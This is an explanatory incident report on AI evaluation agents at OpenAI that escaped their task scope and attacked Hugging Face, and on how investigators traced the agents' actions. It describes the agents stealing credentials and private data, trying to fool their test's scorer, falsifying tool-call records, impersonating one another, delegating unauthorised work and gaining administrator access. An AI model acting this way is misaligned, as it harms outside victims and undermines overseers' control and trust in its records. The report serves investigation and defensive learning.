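Three matches linked the two companies' findings on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. When they told Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the same third-party account and the hostname of OpenAI's internal server. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its role when it asked for credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been.

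The matches are much stronger evidence together than separately. OpenAI doesn't identify the two credentials, and the agents had found some of the credentials they used exposed on the public internet, where anyone could have found them. The hostname is more specific because it belongs to an OpenAI server. The companies had no shared identifier like the trace ID that the retailer could send to its supplier, so they had to compare what the agents had left behind. They made the connection nine days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems.

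The OpenAI and Hugging Face timelines still differ in places. Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running commands with full control of the outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI's timeline lists the first confirmed access of that kind, apparently to the same sandbox, at 11:34. Hugging Face's earlier time is probably more accurate because it had logs from the sandbox itself.

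### Tracing messages to individual agents

Identifying OpenAI still left hundreds of agents that could have been responsible. Hugging Face's timeline summary refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one. Hugging Face's servers received requests and stolen credentials, but these were not enough to distinguish the separate runs behind them.

Wijk and colleagues had two sets of records from inside OpenAI. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. To trace a message, they had to find which tool call in the transcripts had written it.

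The names on the board were weak evidence of who had written a message, because agents chose their own names and could use another agent's. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, and 19 of them signed 429 messages that day, less than 1% of the messages on the board. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first posted the key, but not which of OpenAI's runs that was. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

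To test how well they could trace messages, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files. An AI system traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more only to an agent, leaving one unattributed. For most of the six, the relevant part of the transcript was missing. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

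The second figure comes from a sample of only 100, so the true share of messages that someone could trace to an exact action might plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The test also doesn't cover files, and about 23% of the files that the investigators identified were incomplete or corrupted.

The result depended on having the right transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Using those, the investigators could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack, and OpenAI's own check suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. A simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from those days that mentioned the board's location found most of the missing agents.

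With the fuller set of records, the investigators could follow a request from one agent to another. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the board asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Another agent posted some the next day, and hundreds of agents joined the attack on 11 July. One link is still uncertain, because the investigators inferred from the second agent's reasoning who had passed the task to it.

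No person had authorised this. The instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw in one target program, and one agent noted in its reasoning that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But agents gave one another assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. A delegation record that listed only who had asked whom would have made these assignments look much like legitimate ones, so it would also have needed to show whether a person had authorised the first request in the chain.

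Tracing each action to an agent doesn't show which agent was at fault. If the agent that posted the credentials had failed to find them, another of the hundreds looking for ways to cheat might have succeeded. Changing any single step might therefore not have prevented the intrusion, so the usual counterfactual test might not find any agent at fault. The design of the evaluation may explain more than any single agent's actions. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

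From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents wanted to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Of 100 analyzed agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work. An AI system classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail. Still, a log of actions alone could hardly have separated the two motives, because both would lead an agent to search the same private datasets.

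### Missing times and false entries

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the timestamps in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a web server's reply, and assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced.

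They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had close neighbours. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the method's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

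These times are accurate enough to show which day an agent joined the attack, and usually the hour, but may not show which of two agents made a discovery first. Some agents ignored discoveries that others had apparently made earlier, and the investigators had to consider incorrect times as a possible explanation.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the record of at least one tool call. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their AI classifier missed several examples, and more careful falsification would be harder to detect. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is consistent with the investigators' findings only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave them, or if OpenAI had not observed these cases.

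Agents could also have edited or deleted messages on the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator access to the board's server a week earlier. The investigators consider this unlikely, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and the agents had little reason to do so. But the investigators had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents regained that access, so they could not check what happened that day.

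### What it cost to have AI systems read the logs

The 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, were too much for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

That comes to roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered repeated searches and analysis of the board. By the earlier estimate, storing a year of full-content logs from 1,000 agents would cost about $55 a month, so reading the logs in an investigation like this one can cost far more than storing them.

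The AI analysts were fast but unreliable. They produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of this output. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had disguised a malicious change to a private repository but did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

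GPT-5.6 Sol also had something of a conflict of interest, because it was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and those agents had cooperated with others in work they knew to be out of bounds. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company would have been better for checking at least some of the findings.

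Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 events and reports that this took hours instead of days. The work included decoding, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. Hugging Face reports no error rate for the AI analysis, so its accuracy is harder to judge than its speed.

Safeguards meant to stop attackers also hindered both teams. Commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem until OpenAI turned off the relevant safeguards for them. An outside investigator without such help would need their own capable model, preferably one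 tested before an incident.

### The limits that OpenAI set

OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Several subjects were out of scope:

- earlier message boards that agents had used during training since May;
- the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
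- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident.

The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not collect it from the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators state that, except where they say so, the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting decisions.

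The figure of just over 90% therefore applies to one message board in one week. For the period before 6 July, the investigators saw only one transcript. OpenAI moved to a new server that day. It says the move erased the messages on the earlier board, but that it preserved the old server's storage, so some of that evidence may still exist.

### What responders could undo

Both companies mostly replaced damaged systems and made stolen credentials useless, instead of repairing individual changes:

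| Affected | What responders did | What they could not recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's credentials | Revoked and replaced them | Anything the agents copied while the credentials worked |
| Hugging Face's servers | Closed the entry points and rebuilt the compromised machines | Data that had already left them |
| OpenAI's internal package server | Disabled 311 repositories used for the board and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Credentials and methods already shared between agents |
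| OpenAI's wider research systems | Began rebuilding the cluster, database and storage | Secrets that agents had already read |

Replacing a credential worked well because it made every copy useless at once, wherever it was. The transcripts confirm this, since some of the remaining agents noted on 13 July that their Hugging Face credentials had stopped working.

Nothing similar exists for source code or data. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and a 731 MB private file from a user's account. They also placed encrypted copies of some private data in public datasets. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. OpenAI preserved the files the agents had left in the third-party account and began removing the public copies, but someone else may have downloaded a copy before it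 was deleted.

Rebuilding a compromised server also doesn't remove the cause of the compromise. After the outage in early July, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a clean replacement on 6 July. ExploitGym tests resumed the next day, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. They were still working on the same impossible tasks, and they had found the replacement's own flaws.

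The unnoticed theft of a key caused another setback. On 13 July, agents took the key that the new server used to sign administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found a copy among material left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI could have made the copy useless by replacing the key, but had no reason to do so until an alert that same day.

Hugging Face's checks on its code show why it matters to log events as well as inspect what remains. According to noze, the company's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its code. OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private repository and opened a draft change, but that the change never took effect and the branch no longer exists. Both accounts can be true if the review examined only what was left. If the branch had triggered a lasting effect elsewhere, such a review would have missed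 it.

Selectively reverting the agents' changes would have been risky. The investigators could not trace every message even after weeks of work, and the responders on 20 July knew far less. One overlooked account could have let the agents back in. Rebuilding everything took more work but did not require a complete list of what the agents had changed.

### Records that might have helped

Nobody has rerun the incident with different records, so any claim about what would have helped is an inference.

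OpenAI might have linked the intrusion to its own agents sooner if it had been able to search a log of outgoing connections, kept where the agents couldn't reach it. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a possible victim, and searching the log for connections to Hugging Face might have led it to its own agents that day. The log would have had to be separate from the package server, because the agents' traffic passed through that server and they eventually took control of it.

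Giving each run its own credential would probably have saved the investigators the most work. Before the rebuild in July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package server. OpenAI removed it from new workloads, but agents on the next board still identified themselves only by names they had made up. If the server had required a different credential for each run and logged it with each message, the investigators could have looked up most authors instead of searching 1,300 transcripts. The logged credentials would have been less reliable once agents had administrator access and could create their own accounts.

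It would also have been simple to record the time of every action, which would have made the estimates unnecessary, and to send each transcript entry to separate storage as it was written. Separate storage might have saved some of the activity lost when an agent's working environment reset, which the investigators put at 3% to 4%. A second record of tool calls, kept outside the agents' environment, could have exposed the falsified calls.

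Signed receipts from Hugging Face would have helped less with attribution. The agents used other people's credentials, so the receipts would have gone to those people. One of them might have noticed unfamiliar activity and reported it, but the receipt wouldn't have linked the activity to OpenAI.

More records would not have solved the problem of interpreting them. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had already linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. At Hugging Face, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but according to noze, nobody prioritized them enough to connect them in time. OpenAI now runs a monitor that reads agents' reasoning and actions. It believes this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim is made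 in hindsight and assumes the people who received the alert would have stopped the test.
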